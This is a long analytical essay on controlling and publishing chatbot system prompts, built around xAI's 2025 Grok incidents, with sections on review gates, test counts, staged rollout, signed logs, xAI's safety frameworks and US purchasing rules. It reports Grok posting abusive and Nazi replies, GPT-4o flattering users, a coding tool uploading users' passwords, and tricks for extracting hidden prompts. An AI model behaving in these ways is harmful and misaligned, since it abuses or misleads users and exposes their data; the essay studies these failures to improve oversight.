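Change control can stop a faulty change before it goes live, while a rollback threshold limits the harm afterward. Developers often treat prompts more casually than code. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) describes developers who managed prompt changes mostly by hand. One mentioned "hundreds of prompts", and details of old versions got confused or lost.

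### From a proposal to the live bot

Suppose an employee wants to add "Match the tone of the thread" to a bot's prompt. She first writes a proposal that includes the new line and her reason for it, perhaps that the bot sounds stiff when people are joking. Others can then test the line against that reason. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), which looks at system prompts from the users' side, recommends logging each change with its rationale. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) has a fuller list for hiring software that would also work for a chatbot. It includes the old and new versions, when the change took effect, who initiated it and which parts of the system it affects.

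A second person then has to approve the proposed change. A good reviewer would ask how the proposed line would affect Grok's replies in a hateful thread. At xAI in February 2025, asking a colleague seems to have been optional, so the software should block any edit that a second person hasn't approved.

The next safeguard is to separate the right to merge a prompt edit from the right to deploy it, because a company can easily give both to the same person. Merging adds an approved edit to the official copy of the prompt, and deploying puts that copy on the live servers. If the servers accept text only from the official copy, and the author of an edit can't deploy it, nobody can change the live prompt alone. *Promptware Engineering* (2025) recommends access controls for prompts so that changes are "authorized and traceable".

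The next step is automated regression testing, which checks that what used to work still does. According to *CASPER* (2026), each chatbot test consists of a prompt and the expected answer, and any change to the system should trigger the tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests a frozen suite, a fixed set of important cases and past failures that runs whenever the prompt template changes. The tests look for broken rules, such as a weakened refusal, and don't require new answers to match the old ones word for word. For Grok, the suite could include the question about who spreads misinformation, photographs of dogs and the threads of 8 July.

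The company should score each kind of test separately. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) did this in *Test Before You Deploy*, using 25 programming prompts on seven of Anthropic's Claude models. Answers on database queries and logins stayed mostly stable across models, while tasks that required a strict data format often went wrong. An average over all the prompts could have hidden this difference. Similarly, a system prompt line that makes a bot more pleasant in a thousand friendly threads but vicious in ten hostile ones can still raise its average score.

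If the tests pass, the new version goes to a small share of traffic, with alerts set for unusual output. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests adding canary test cases, questions with characteristic answers that reveal when a model's personality has shifted. A company can keep asking them after release.

All of this should go into a tamper-evident log. In one common design, each entry contains a hash of the previous entry, a short fingerprint computed from its text. Changing even one letter of an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) also calls for logs that connect each output to the exact prompt version that produced it. With such a log, xAI staff could have sorted the bad replies by prompt version and seen within minutes which change they followed.

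Finally, somebody has to delete instructions that are no longer in use. Programmers often keep them in case they need them again, but the version history already has a copy.

### The failures of 2025 at each gate

The table gives a judgement of what each gate would have done. The last column relies on xAI's account of July.

| Gate | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reason and second approver | Should have stopped it, though one review reportedly missed the line | xAI had a review process, but someone got round it | Little use unless the reviewer saw the text the update added |
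| Separate deployment rights | Would have stopped one person acting alone | The same, unless the editor could overrule the system | No effect on an approved update |
| Behaviour tests | Only with questions about Musk, Trump and misinformation | Likely to catch it with a few dozen ordinary threads | Only with hostile threads run through the whole system |
| Small share of traffic | Fewer users affected | Fewer users affected, and the fault easy to notice | Fewer users affected, but the fault slower to appear |
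| Alerts | Unlikely to help, since the replies looked normal | Would help if set for a sudden rise in one topic | Would help if the filter recognised the abuse |
| Tamper-evident log | Would identify the editor and the time | The same | Would connect the replies with the update |
| Removal of dead instructions | No effect | No effect | Would have prevented it |

February and May were failures of authorisation. In each case, by xAI's account, somebody changed the live prompt without the approval the company expected.

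The extra checks that xAI promised in May might not have helped in July even if they had worked perfectly, because xAI hasn't claimed that anyone acted without permission that time. A software update brought back old instructions, and nobody noticed this before release. In its July statement, preserved on *Groks instructies*, xAI refers to the standard practice it follows before releasing changes to the bot. If staff followed that practice on 7 July, it didn't catch the fault.

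### Checking the text the model receives

A company that reviews only the prompt file can miss instructions that its software adds afterwards, so the review has to cover the fully assembled prompt.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a registry that stores a hash of every approved prompt. Each time the system calls the model, it compares the hash of the prompt in use with the registered one. If they differ, the system raises an alert and suspends the AI agent until someone reviews the change. This check would have caught the February and May edits at the first reply, unless the editor could also change the registry.

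In July, a hash of the template file would not have revealed the added lines, because by xAI's account they came from elsewhere. The system would have detected them at once if it had hashed all the company's instructions just before they reached the model.

The second kind of hash is harder to build. The complete input contains a different question and thread every time, so the software has to separate the company's text from the users' text before computing the hash. The company's text also varies, since a template with ten on-off conditions can produce up to 1,024 legitimate versions. One solution is to register each block of instructions separately and reject any unregistered block.

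A simpler check needs neither hashes nor a model. Before an update goes live, a program can feed the same few sample threads to the old and new software and show a reviewer every difference in the assembled input. If the samples had taken the same path as live posts, that comparison would have shown eleven new instructions on 7 July, including one for Grok to reflect the tone of the post. A reviewer might still have thought the instructions harmless, but would at least have asked why a software update was adding them.

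*AI Assurance* (2026) recommends not changing a model and its prompts together, but testing one first and then the other separately. The same reasoning applies to xAI's two July changes, the published edit on Sunday and the code update on Monday. Even if each had passed its own tests, xAI still needed to test them together.

### How many tests are enough

Chatbots give varying answers to the same input, so one good answer proves little. Chishti and colleagues ran each of their prompts three to five times and saw some pass in one run and fail in another. They list the number of runs needed as an open research problem. A simple formula does exist for the easiest version of the problem.

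If a fault appears in a share *p* of replies, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. To see the fault at least once with 95% probability, a tester needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

It takes 29 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 10% of replies. The number rises to 299 for a fault in 1% of replies and 2,995 for a fault in 0.1%. Five runs of one prompt would miss the 10% fault 59% of the time.

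The May fault resembles the 10% case, or one even easier to detect. Users encountered it under posts about baseball, dogs and television. Gizmodo's reporter got one reply about South Africa in three attempts. That is far too few attempts to estimate a rate, but the fault was clearly common in ordinary conversations. Testing on thirty assorted threads would very probably have revealed it.

The July fault looks more like the 0.1% case, at least in ordinary traffic. As an invented example, suppose that hostile threads make up 0.5% of what people ask a bot about, and that the fault produces an abusive reply in 20% of them and nowhere else. The fault then appears in 0.1% of replies to a random sample of threads, and a tester needs about 3,000 tests to be reasonably sure of seeing it. If the tester uses only hostile threads, 14 tests are enough. If the test set contains no hostile threads, the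 tester will never see the fault.

The July update could have passed a test made up of many polite questions, because the old instructions told Grok to copy the tone of the thread. The test results would have depended largely on the tone of the test threads.

The line added to Grok's system prompt in February affected answers to one narrow kind of question, which might not come up once in 3,000 random threads. But anyone who had read the line could have quickly tested it by asking Grok who spreads the most misinformation. Good tests therefore depend partly on human review, because a person who reads the edit can guess where it might go wrong.

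The formula also works only if a good version never fails. In the dataset that Migliarini and colleagues collected, a program flagged 0.09% of Grok's replies as abusive over several months, so 3,000 ordinary tests might turn up two or three such replies even if nothing had changed. One abusive reply therefore doesn't show that a new prompt is worse. The tester has to run the old and new versions on the same threads and compare the counts, which takes more tests.

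Some faults are too rare to show up in any practical number of tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that a model can seem safe in a small trial and still give dangerous answers once it handles billions of requests. The paper estimates how likely each test question is to produce the bad behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of questions grows, so the method can forecast risks for up to about a thousand times as many questions as were tested. A company could use such a forecast to decide whether a system prompt that passed 3,000 tests is safe enough for three million replies.

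### Releasing a change to a few users first

The invented bot from the discussion of exposure time posts 1,000 replies an hour, and a faulty change makes 2% of them abusive. By the same formula, it takes 149 replies to have a 95% chance of at least one abusive reply. The new version posts that many within nine minutes on full release, but takes about 15 hours if it handles only 1% of replies.

Either way, about three of those 149 replies are abusive, so a small release reduces the harm only after the first warning. If staff need seven hours to investigate and decide, a bot on full release posts another 140 abusive replies in that time, while one on limited release posts one or two. A small release is therefore especially useful to a company that reacts slowly. It would also have made the July fault harder to exploit, because a provocation that worked for one far-right user would usually have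 failed for the next.

xAI knows how to do this. It introduced Grok 4.1, a new model, between 1 and 14 November 2025 by sending early versions to a growing share of traffic on X, the website and the mobile apps. In xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company writes that it ran blind comparisons throughout the two weeks, and that the new model's answers won 64.78% of the time against those of the previous one.

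Those comparisons measured preference, so they could easily miss rare faults. If a new model wrote something abusive in one of every thousand replies and lost all of those comparisons, its score would fall only from 64.78% to about 64.72%. The November rollout was also for a model, which took months to train, and xAI's documents don't describe a similar rollout for a prompt edit, even though an edit can change the bot's answers just as suddenly.

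Staged tests can mislead, as OpenAI found in April 2025. Before releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI ran automatic evaluations, had experts talk to the model, and tried it on a small number of users. The evaluations looked good and the users liked it. Some experts felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, and it launched the update because of the positive results. It later said the launch was "the wrong call" and promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good.

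Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a closer parallel to the Grok cases, because the change was to a prompt. The company added a line to the system prompt of its programming tool telling the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Staff tested the line for several weeks and found no loss of quality, and it went live on 16 April 2026. When users complained about the tool, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. It reverted the prompt on 20 April.

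Two earlier changes to the tool in March had also drawn complaints, and by 10 April Anthropic had undone one and fixed the other. The three changes affected different users on different schedules, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the reports from ordinary complaints. One of the March changes contained a bug that dropped part of the model's earlier reasoning, and neither human reviewers nor automated tests caught it. The company now says it will run a broad set of evaluations for every change to this prompt, keep testing the effect of individual lines, and introduce risky changes gradually. It has also built tools that make prompt edits easier to review and audit.

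Anthropic has described its prompt review in much more detail than xAI has, but its account also shows that review can miss problems. Anthropic's line passed weeks of testing because the first set of tests didn't measure what it damaged. The line made the tool write worse code for some users, a much milder harm than Grok's public insults in July.

### What xAI has committed to since July 2025

xAI published its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) on 20 August 2025, six weeks after Grok's Hitler replies. The framework deals with two kinds of danger, malicious use (chiefly help with weapons or large cyberattacks) and loss of control over an AI system. It has no procedure for reviewing changes to system prompts. A footnote mentions OpenAI's trouble with flattery, but the framework doesn't discuss what Grok posted in May and July.

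The framework requires that, before deployment, a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls these thresholds "near-meaningless", and the second is generous. Neither would have detected any of the 2025 failures, which didn't involve weapons or lies told under pressure.

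xAI also describes Grok's public presence on X as a way to evaluate the model in the real world, because the company can watch the replies and respond quickly. There is some sense in this, as X users did find each of the faults. But it makes the public part of the test, and the people whom Grok insulted hadn't agreed to take part.

The framework counts the system prompt among xAI's safeguards. The company uses the prompt to tell models to refuse criminal requests and not to deceive users. An unreviewed edit could weaken a protection xAI relies on, even if the editor only wanted to change the bot's tone. This is a strong reason to review prompt changes under the framework.

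xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) replaced this document at the end of December. It adds alerts when a system crosses a threshold, regular audits by the staff responsible for each risk, and reviews before deployment that consider test results and how well the safeguards work. These are useful parts of change control, but xAI applies them to models and doesn't mention edits to a live prompt.

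The version in force since 30 June 2026, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), drops both numerical limits. It promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, and says that xAI "may" run smaller evaluations in four situations:

- xAI releases an updated model.
- A serious incident occurs.
- The model's use, or the way xAI builds it into its products, materially increases the risk.
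- xAI has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting a risk have materially changed.

A prompt edit could fall under the third or fourth situation, but only if someone at xAI first judged it risky. Whoever wrote the July update presumably didn't think it was. xAI could avoid relying on that judgement by requiring at least a short test for every change to the assembled text.

The security passages of the 2026 framework are the most relevant to the May problem. In them, xAI lists insiders as a threat and says that it gives staff only the access they need and reviews that access regularly. These controls may well cover the live prompt, but xAI doesn't say so in the framework. The additional checks that xAI promised in May 2025 may also exist, but none of the three documents describes them.

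### Changes that the owner orders

A second approver can stop a junior employee from changing the system prompt, but it is less clear whether a reviewer could reject an edit that Elon Musk wanted, because he controls the company. Musk complained about Grok's answers before several of the changes in 2025. Gizmodo's *MechaHitler Is SpaceX's Problem Now* describes the July update as an attempt to correct what he called a "center-left bias".

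The board of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is unlikely to step in. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a document for investors in its June 2026 public share sale, Musk can elect a majority of the board as long as he holds most of the votes attached to one class of shares, and the rest as long as he holds most of the votes overall. Nasdaq exempts companies controlled by one person from some of its governance rules, and SpaceX planned to rely on such exemptions.

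The purpose of change control is to find out what an edit does before the public does, and an owner has as much interest in this as anyone. It doesn't have to prevent him from deciding what opinions his product expresses, as a newspaper owner may. Tests on hostile threads would have helped Musk in July, whatever he thought of Grok's politics.

No internal gate can stop an owner who sees a bad test result and goes ahead, but a good log can record the decision. Such logs usually link their entries in a chain of hashes. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper about screening genetic designs, explains that this doesn't protect a log from a person who controls both the log and the program that checks it. That person can rewrite the entries from any point and recompute the later hashes. They can also cut off the end, because the beginning of a valid chain is still a valid chain. The remedy is to give the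 latest hash and the number of entries to an outsider, who can then detect either change without seeing the prompts.

Employees could also act as a check, since xAI's frameworks let them report breaches anonymously, with protection from retaliation. But under a framework with no rule about prompt edits, an employee has little to report when someone skips the review. *Who Controls the Conversation?* argues that regulators, researchers, journalists and civil society groups should audit system prompts, because a company has mixed motives about disclosing them and may not see all the harm the prompts do.

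### Legal duties after release

Rules from outside a company can bind its owner as well as its staff. The two most relevant are California's law on frontier AI (the most advanced models) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but neither seems to require a company to test an ordinary prompt edit.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building*. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. The law requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers.

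The main obstacle to applying SB 53 to Grok's prompt edits is the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which xAI quotes in its December framework. It covers a single incident where an advanced model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons, serious crimes without human oversight, or escape from control. Even if a prompt edit can count as a change to a model under the law, Grok's replies in May and July fell far short of this threshold. Removing Grok's instructions to refuse requests about weapons would be more serious because it would conflict with the framework xAI published to comply with the law.

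Lawmakers deliberately kept the act narrow. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the act's approach as "very light-touch". Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains that the final law omits the outside audits and "kill switch" that earlier proposals would have required for certain AI systems. The law also creates no new liability for harm that an AI system causes, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

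The EU's code of practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. xAI drew on the code's safety chapter for its 2026 framework, so the four situations in that framework give some idea of how the company understands the code. On that reading, a prompt-only change calls for a new evaluation only if it materially increases the risk or leads to a serious incident. The EU's reading may be stricter. The framework also covers harmful manipulation and says that severe harms may affect fundamental rights, so a prompt that slanted a widely used bot before an election might call for a new evaluation, while one that made the bot rude wouldn't.

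The AI Act has more specific logging rules for high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* suggests that, to comply with these rules, companies ask which tests must pass after a modification and whom they must notify if the modification is substantial. A bot that answers questions on a social network isn't obviously a high-risk system, but these would be sensible questions for xAI too.

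Regulators have dealt with Grok after the harm occurred. Sexualised images of women and children that Grok had generated spread on X in late 2025 and early 2026, and Ireland's data protection authority opened an investigation in February 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post. By then xAI had announced new restrictions. Such an investigation can lead to penalties and make a company more careful, but it starts long after a reviewer could have stopped the change.

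## Publishing the prompts as a check on xAI

In May 2025 xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and to let the public comment on every change. The repository gave outsiders an official text to compare with Grok's behaviour, which they did not have in February.

### What xAI published

The files are Jinja templates, so they show the instructions Grok might receive, not the final prompt used for a particular reply. A reader has to guess which optional sentences the program included on a given day.

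SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an automatic summary of the repository, lists prompts for the Grok 3 chat assistant, a research feature called DeepSearch, the "Explain this post" button and the @grok bot. By November 2025 xAI had added Grok 4 and "injected prefix prompts" for the API, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices. As the name suggests, xAI puts these prefixes before whatever a developer sends. Developers may therefore not control every instruction the model receives, and The New York Times's API tests may have included some of xAI's wording.

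xAI released the files under the GNU Affero General Public License. Anyone can copy and adapt them, but must publish their own version under the same licence, even if they only offer it over a network. The licence puts no such duty on xAI, which owns the text, so it doesn't oblige the company to keep the files current.

GitHub lets anyone comment on the prompts by opening an "issue" or propose new wording in a "pull request". xAI's repository had 46 open issues and 25 open pull requests in late October 2025, and 66 and 27 eleven months later. The backlog grew, but these counts leave out anything xAI has closed, so they don't show how many comments it answered. In May 2026, SourcePulse rated the repository's responsiveness "Inactive".

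The published history began with the prompt from after the May repair. Five days later it still contained only one commit (a saved change), as an anonymous commenter complained under isaacfrond's post *X Reveals Grok System Prompt*. The files therefore couldn't show what someone had added on 14 May.

### Anthropic published first

xAI wasn't the first large AI company to do this. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic shared the system prompt of Claude 3 once in March 2024, and since August 2024 has published the prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps. Anthropic also promised to log its changes. That was nine months before xAI's repository, and without a scandal to prompt it.

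The institute compared companies' transparency about system prompts in July and November 2025. In July it counted prompts for six Claude models, with four updates for one of them. In November it listed five models, two of them with three updates each. It also found in November that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had no transparency on system prompts for their most advanced systems. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* had reported in May that xAI and Anthropic were two of the few big companies to publish theirs.

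Anthropic's prompt archive is also incomplete. It doesn't cover the API or include the descriptions of the tools Claude can use, which are also instructions to the model. xAI published prompts for more kinds of products, including a bot that replies in public.

xAI's format also made changes easier to follow, because GitHub shows each edit next to the wording it replaced. Anthropic publishes its prompts on an ordinary web page. To compare versions the same way, the programmer Simon Willison had to use an AI tool to split that page into files with invented commit dates, as he describes in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, a collection of his blog posts.

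The Future of Life Institute was too generous to xAI in November when it wrote that the company "regularly releases the full text" of its prompts. xAI had admitted in July that the bot had run on instructions missing from the repository. The releases were also not very regular by then. In late October, the most recent update was from 2 September, at least 52 days earlier. The institute also misdated the February 2025 episode to 2024 in both editions.

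### Four things a published prompt can offer

A company can publish a prompt without publishing all of it, and it can publish the whole text a week late. Four properties are worth keeping apart:

- Disclosure means that outsiders can read some official version of the prompt.
- Completeness means that this version contains every instruction the company gives the model.
- Timeliness means that a change becomes public when it goes live.
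- Proof of use means that outsiders can confirm that the live system runs on the published text.

xAI offered disclosure from May 2025, and it was useful. Reporters saw the edit of 6 July and its removal two days later, and could put old versions back into the API to see how the answers differed. On 15 July, when xAI announced its repairs to Grok 4, it put the new wording on GitHub the same day. Willison could link his readers to the individual commits. A company that announces a "tweak" without showing the text gives critics much less to work with.

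Grok's Nazi replies in July showed how incomplete the repository was. Willison had studied the prompts more closely than most people, and when Grok 4 came out, his "best guess" was that the public lines about media bias and political incorrectness had caused the replies. Two days later xAI blamed other instructions. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison (2025) looked for a sentence from those instructions in the published history and didn't find it. He corrected his earlier post, which had pointed to the wrong lines.

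The repository helped here, because without a published history nobody outside xAI could have shown that the sentence was missing from it. But they could check this only because xAI had quoted the instructions in its statement. If xAI had apologised in general terms, people would probably have continued to accept the public lines as the explanation.

xAI may have published an incomplete prompt without meaning to hide anything. Staff may not have known that the old instructions were live, and may have published the file they thought Grok was using.

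Willison called xAI's manual updates to the repository "clearly not adequate for the job" and advised the company to update it automatically whenever a new prompt went live. xAI's own dates don't show how late its postings were, because for most edits the company didn't separately say when the change went live.

xAI offered no proof of use at all. A reader had to trust that the company's servers ran what GitHub displayed.

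### Grok 4 Heavy and the persona prompts

Grok 4 Heavy is a slower version of Grok 4 that xAI sold in July 2025 to subscribers paying $300 a month. An anonymous subscriber asked it for its system prompt, and after 98 seconds it answered that it couldn't show the prompt. The subscriber then asked whether it had been instructed not to, and it replied "Yes". Sometimes it began to print parts of the prompt and then stopped, as though another program had cut it off.

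This looked like a policy reversal. Igor Babuschkin had written in February that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected, and that post had since disappeared from X.

Willison reported the complaint and then qualified it in two updates. In the first, he suggested that the website may have failed to display text containing XML tags, which are labels in angle brackets that Grok's prompt apparently includes. Another user had asked Grok 4 Heavy to replace the brackets with underscores and got what looked like a prompt. In the second update, Willison pointed out that Heavy might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt in a search and repeated it. He thought it was impossible to tell from outside whether this had happened.

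There is no good evidence that xAI concealed Heavy's prompt on purpose. The model's "Yes" is weak evidence, because the question was leading and chatbots' accounts of their own instructions are unreliable. A published file for Heavy would have settled the dispute, but the Future of Life Institute's November list has no separate entry for it.

In August 2025, 404 Media and TechCrunch reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for several of its personas, characters users can choose to talk to. One was a "crazy conspiracist", written to believe in wild conspiracy theories. A persona chosen for entertainment is different from a bot that volunteers conspiracy theories under a stranger's photograph, but these prompts were still operator instructions for a live product, and people learned of them from a leak. The personas don't appear in the institute's November list either.

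### The repository after November 2025

xAI last updated the repository on 18 November 2025, according to the page that SpaceXAI had on GitHub on 23 September 2026. The repository had been public for about six months by then, and it has now gone more than ten months without a change. The company hasn't abandoned GitHub. It updated three other projects on 10 September 2026, including the code that ranks posts on X.

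The last update came one day after the date on xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), which suggests that the update was connected with the new model. The card reports safety tests of Grok 4.1 run with its "production system prompt". If xAI posted that prompt, outsiders could try to repeat the tests under similar conditions.

xAI reportedly edited the prompts on GitHub in response to the flattery episode in November. That edit must have been part of the 18 November update or an earlier one, unless the report was mistaken.

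xAI has released a good deal since then. xAI's *Grok Voice 3.0*, a page that also lists earlier announcements, includes Grok 4.5, a new voice model, a set of always-on agents and, on 12 August 2026, Grok 4.6. The repository can't contain a prompt that xAI wrote for any of these after November 2025. An unofficial collection has a page called *Grok 4.2* with what it presents as that model's prompt, in which Grok leads a team of agents named Harper, Benjamin and Lucas. Nobody has confirmed the text, and readers are back to relying on extracted prompts, as they were before May 2025.

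In April 2026 Willison wrote that Anthropic was "the only major AI lab" to publish the system prompts for its chat products. Taken literally, this overlooks xAI's files, which were still online and which he had often discussed, but it describes current practice well because xAI hadn't updated those files for five months. They could be current only if xAI hadn't changed its prompts in that time, which seems unlikely given that it made at least six prompt edits in eight days in July 2025. Anthropic was still publishing its prompts in August 2026, when Willison quoted a passage explaining events from that June in the prompt for Claude Opus 5, a newer model.

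xAI did publish software in 2026. In July, users found that its coding tool, Grok Build, could upload a whole directory of their files to xAI's servers, and one user watched it take passwords and private documents. The company disabled the feature and released the tool's entire code, as Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, reports. Code of this kind normally includes the prompts the tool uses. As in May 2025, xAI published after a scandal, and only for the product involved. The code for a programming tool doesn't show what the @grok bot receives.

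### How to prove that a published prompt is in use

Outsiders can try to extract the live prompt by asking the model to repeat it. Language models are good at copying text they have just received, and if people using different tricks get the same wording, it is probably right. But publishing a prompt weakens this test for a model that can search the web, because the model may find the public version and recite it, as with Grok 4 Heavy. In that case, a match is no evidence that the published prompt is the one in use.

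Another approach is to compare behaviour, as Kröger and Barkett did. An outsider could put the published prompt into the API, ask the API and the live product the same questions, and compare the answers. This is difficult to do with the bot because its live version also receives a thread and search results. A difference would be a reason to question xAI, but it wouldn't prove that the company had published a false prompt.

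xAI could provide better evidence by having its deployment software publish each prompt as it sends it to the servers. Employees would not have to remember to publish the prompts and could not quietly delay publishing an embarrassing edit. To catch a case like July's, the software would also have to publish the instructions that other programs add.

A signed log would stop the company from changing its story later. Suppose that each time a prompt goes live, the software publishes a short code

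$$c = H(r \,\|\, p)$$

where *p* is the prompt, *r* is a long random number, the bars mean that the software joins the two, and *H* is a hash function. The company adds the time and a digital signature, so that it can't later deny having issued the entry. When it publishes *p* and *r*, anyone can recompute *c* and see whether the text is the one it committed to. The random number is there because a short edit may be guessable. Without *r*, an outsider could compute the hashes of a thousand likely sentences and look for a match.

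A log like this would let xAI delay publishing the wording of a change, but not the fact that it had made one. If the log had covered the bot's complete instructions on 7 July 2025, a new entry would have appeared at about 11 p.m. Pacific with no matching edit on GitHub. Outsiders would have learned of the change five days before xAI disclosed it, though they wouldn't have known the new wording.

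The company's own software computes these hashes, so a dishonest operator could log one prompt and send the model another. An outside auditor can test for this by picking live requests at random and comparing their instructions with the log. If every request contains unlogged text, the auditor will find it in the first one. If only 1% do, checking 299 gives a 95% chance of finding it. This takes much less work than looking for bad replies, because a faulty line is visible in every request that contains it, even if it does harm only in hostile threads.

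The auditor has to choose the requests, since the company could otherwise hand over only those that show no problems. This raises few privacy problems for the @grok bot because its threads are already public, but private chats would need more care.

| Measure | What it adds | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Posting by hand, as xAI seems to have done | Disclosure | Whether the text is complete, current and in use |
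| Automatic publication at deployment | Timeliness | Text added by other software, and whether the servers use the published version |
| Signed log | A dated record that the company can't rewrite unnoticed | Whether the logged text is what the model received |
| Outside audit of live requests | Evidence of completeness and use | Requests outside the sample, and changes between audits |

Even all of these together wouldn't reveal what the weights contain. The Decoder reported that Grok 4's prompt didn't instruct it to search for Musk's opinions when it did so, so a fully accurate repository of prompts would have shown nothing wrong. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who worry about very powerful AI, argues in *Make The Prompt Public* that a company that planned carefully could manipulate public opinion through training and get around any rule about prompts. The group therefore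 wants companies to publish their model specs too, the documents that set out the values they try to train into a model.

A verified prompt also wouldn't show what Grok finds when it searches, such as the posts behind the surname fault. xAI mentions a new input filter for Grok 4.1. The filter is a separate model that screens requests, and the system prompt doesn't show what it blocks.

The forecasters had noticed a related problem in May 2025, when some people suggested that the South Africa instruction had come in through a side tool rather than the prompt, which would make prompt transparency "a red herring". xAI's account of the May incident contradicts this, but its account of the July incident describes something very similar.

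### Objections to publishing

Publishing a prompt may help attackers, who can use the exact wording of a rule to look for requests it doesn't cover. But a system prompt is hard to keep secret from people who can question the model repeatedly. In July 2025 Willison tried several ways of extracting the prompt for ChatGPT's study mode and got the same text each time. He thought OpenAI mostly wasn't trying to prevent extraction. Determined attackers can therefore often get an unpublished prompt, while ordinary users and reporters depend on publication.

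Secrecy is easier to justify when the text itself is dangerous, such as a list of weapon-making methods that the model must never mention. The AI Futures Project would let companies redact such passages if they explain why and independent experts confirm that the redactions hide nothing else. None of the lines at issue in 2025 would have qualified, because they were about tone, the media and Musk.

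Companies may also call their prompts trade secrets. A long prompt can take months of testing to develop, and a competitor can copy it in seconds. xAI weakened this argument by publishing its prompts under an open licence. It has a stronger claim to secrecy for the software around the prompt, but an auditor could inspect that under a confidentiality agreement.

The objection that publishing the prompts gives false reassurance is harder to answer, because this has happened. Four months after xAI revealed that some of the text was missing, the Future of Life Institute credited it with publishing the full text. In May 2026, SourcePulse still described the repository as "actively updated", although the same page showed that the last commit was six months old.

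The forecasters reply that companies are usually honest in what they publish, since regulators, investors and journalists punish a lie more harshly than silence. They would also legally protect whistleblowers, so that an employee who knew of a secret prompt could report it. This is a reasonable answer to deliberate fraud, but it does little about a company that doesn't know what its own software is adding, or one that stops updating the files. Labeling each file with its product and when it went into and out of use would partly help, because readers could at least see that a prompt was for last year's model.

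### US federal purchasing rules

On 23 July 2025, fifteen days after the Hitler replies, President Trump signed an order that restricts federal agencies to language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), criticises diversity policies and doesn't mention Grok.

The order bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless a user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the requirement to be open about such judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents, so they don't have to disclose the prompt itself.

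Under this wording, if users can easily read a slanted instruction, the company may have a case that the slant is "readily accessible" and so permitted. Publishing a prompt could then help the company defend a political instruction, as well as let the public see it.

The order's first example is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images, which the order attributes to training. The AI Futures Project, discussing what appears to be the same incident at Google, attributes it to a line in the prompt about showing different genders and ethnicities. If that is right, the prompt would have been the best document for an agency to ask for.

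The guidance that followed in December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), was issued by the head of the White House budget office. It requires agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. System prompts are among the optional items an agency may request if it decides it needs more information. The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it.

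In May 2026 the Department of Energy turned this into a contract clause. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires contractors to supply, if the government asks, information "sufficient to describe" the system prompts that materially affect the model. An agency couldn't compare a description word for word with the live prompts, as it could the full text. Contractors must also give written notice before important changes to a model's architecture, training data, safety policies or content moderation. That list doesn't include prompt edits, though some would presumably count as changes to safety policies.

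Besides relying on documents, the department requires contractors to test their systems for bias, for example with pairs of questions that differ only in political direction. The government can withhold payment if contractors don't correct a failure.

A draft clause that the General Services Administration published for comment in June 2026 goes further. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that the clause names system prompts, training choices and retrieved reference material as routes by which a contractor might introduce bias. The government could run automated tests at any time without warning, using questions it hadn't shown the contractor. A contractor that identifies a change that may materially increase bias would also have to report it within seven days. The draft exempts trade secrets from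 its documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

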